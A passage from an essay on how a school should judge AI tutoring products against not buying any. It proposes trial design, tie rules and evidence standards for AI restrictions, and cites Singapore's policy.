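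The table of scores for Solver and Coach had the same flaw, because it had no column for buying neither. Suppose the school gives its present arrangements (textbooks, a homework club and whatever pupils do with ChatGPT at home) 6 for learners, 5 for teachers, 6 for equity and 9 for sustainability. They average 6.5 and pass every floor, so they beat Coach and the school should buy neither. But perhaps they deserve only 4 for equity, because the pupils who most need help have nobody to ask in the evening. Then the floor that excluded Solver excludes them too, and the school should buy Coach or find some other way to help those pupils.

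A fair test of not adopting therefore puts it through the same trial as the product, with the same closed-book paper and the same floors. It needs three other things:

- A named alternative that costs as much as the product. If the chatbot classes get $39,600 of licences and the others get nothing, the trial tests spending against not spending, and says little about AI.
- A realistic account of how pupils without the school's chatbot use ChatGPT, from a survey that doesn't collect names.
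- A rule for ties, written in advance. If the trial finds no clear difference, the school should choose the option that costs less and collects less data about children, which will usually mean not buying.

Schools that restrict AI should also have to show results. Singapore keeps lessons for younger children mainly on paper, introduces AI gradually as they get older, and lets teachers withhold it. *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, calls these safeguards sensible but points out that they are intentions, not outcomes. In February 2026 the education minister, Desmond Lee, had said his ministry had no data from Singapore on whether AI erodes pupils' cognitive abilities and was studying the question. A school that bans chatbots to protect its pupils' thinking also has no evidence that the ban works until it tests what they can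 do.
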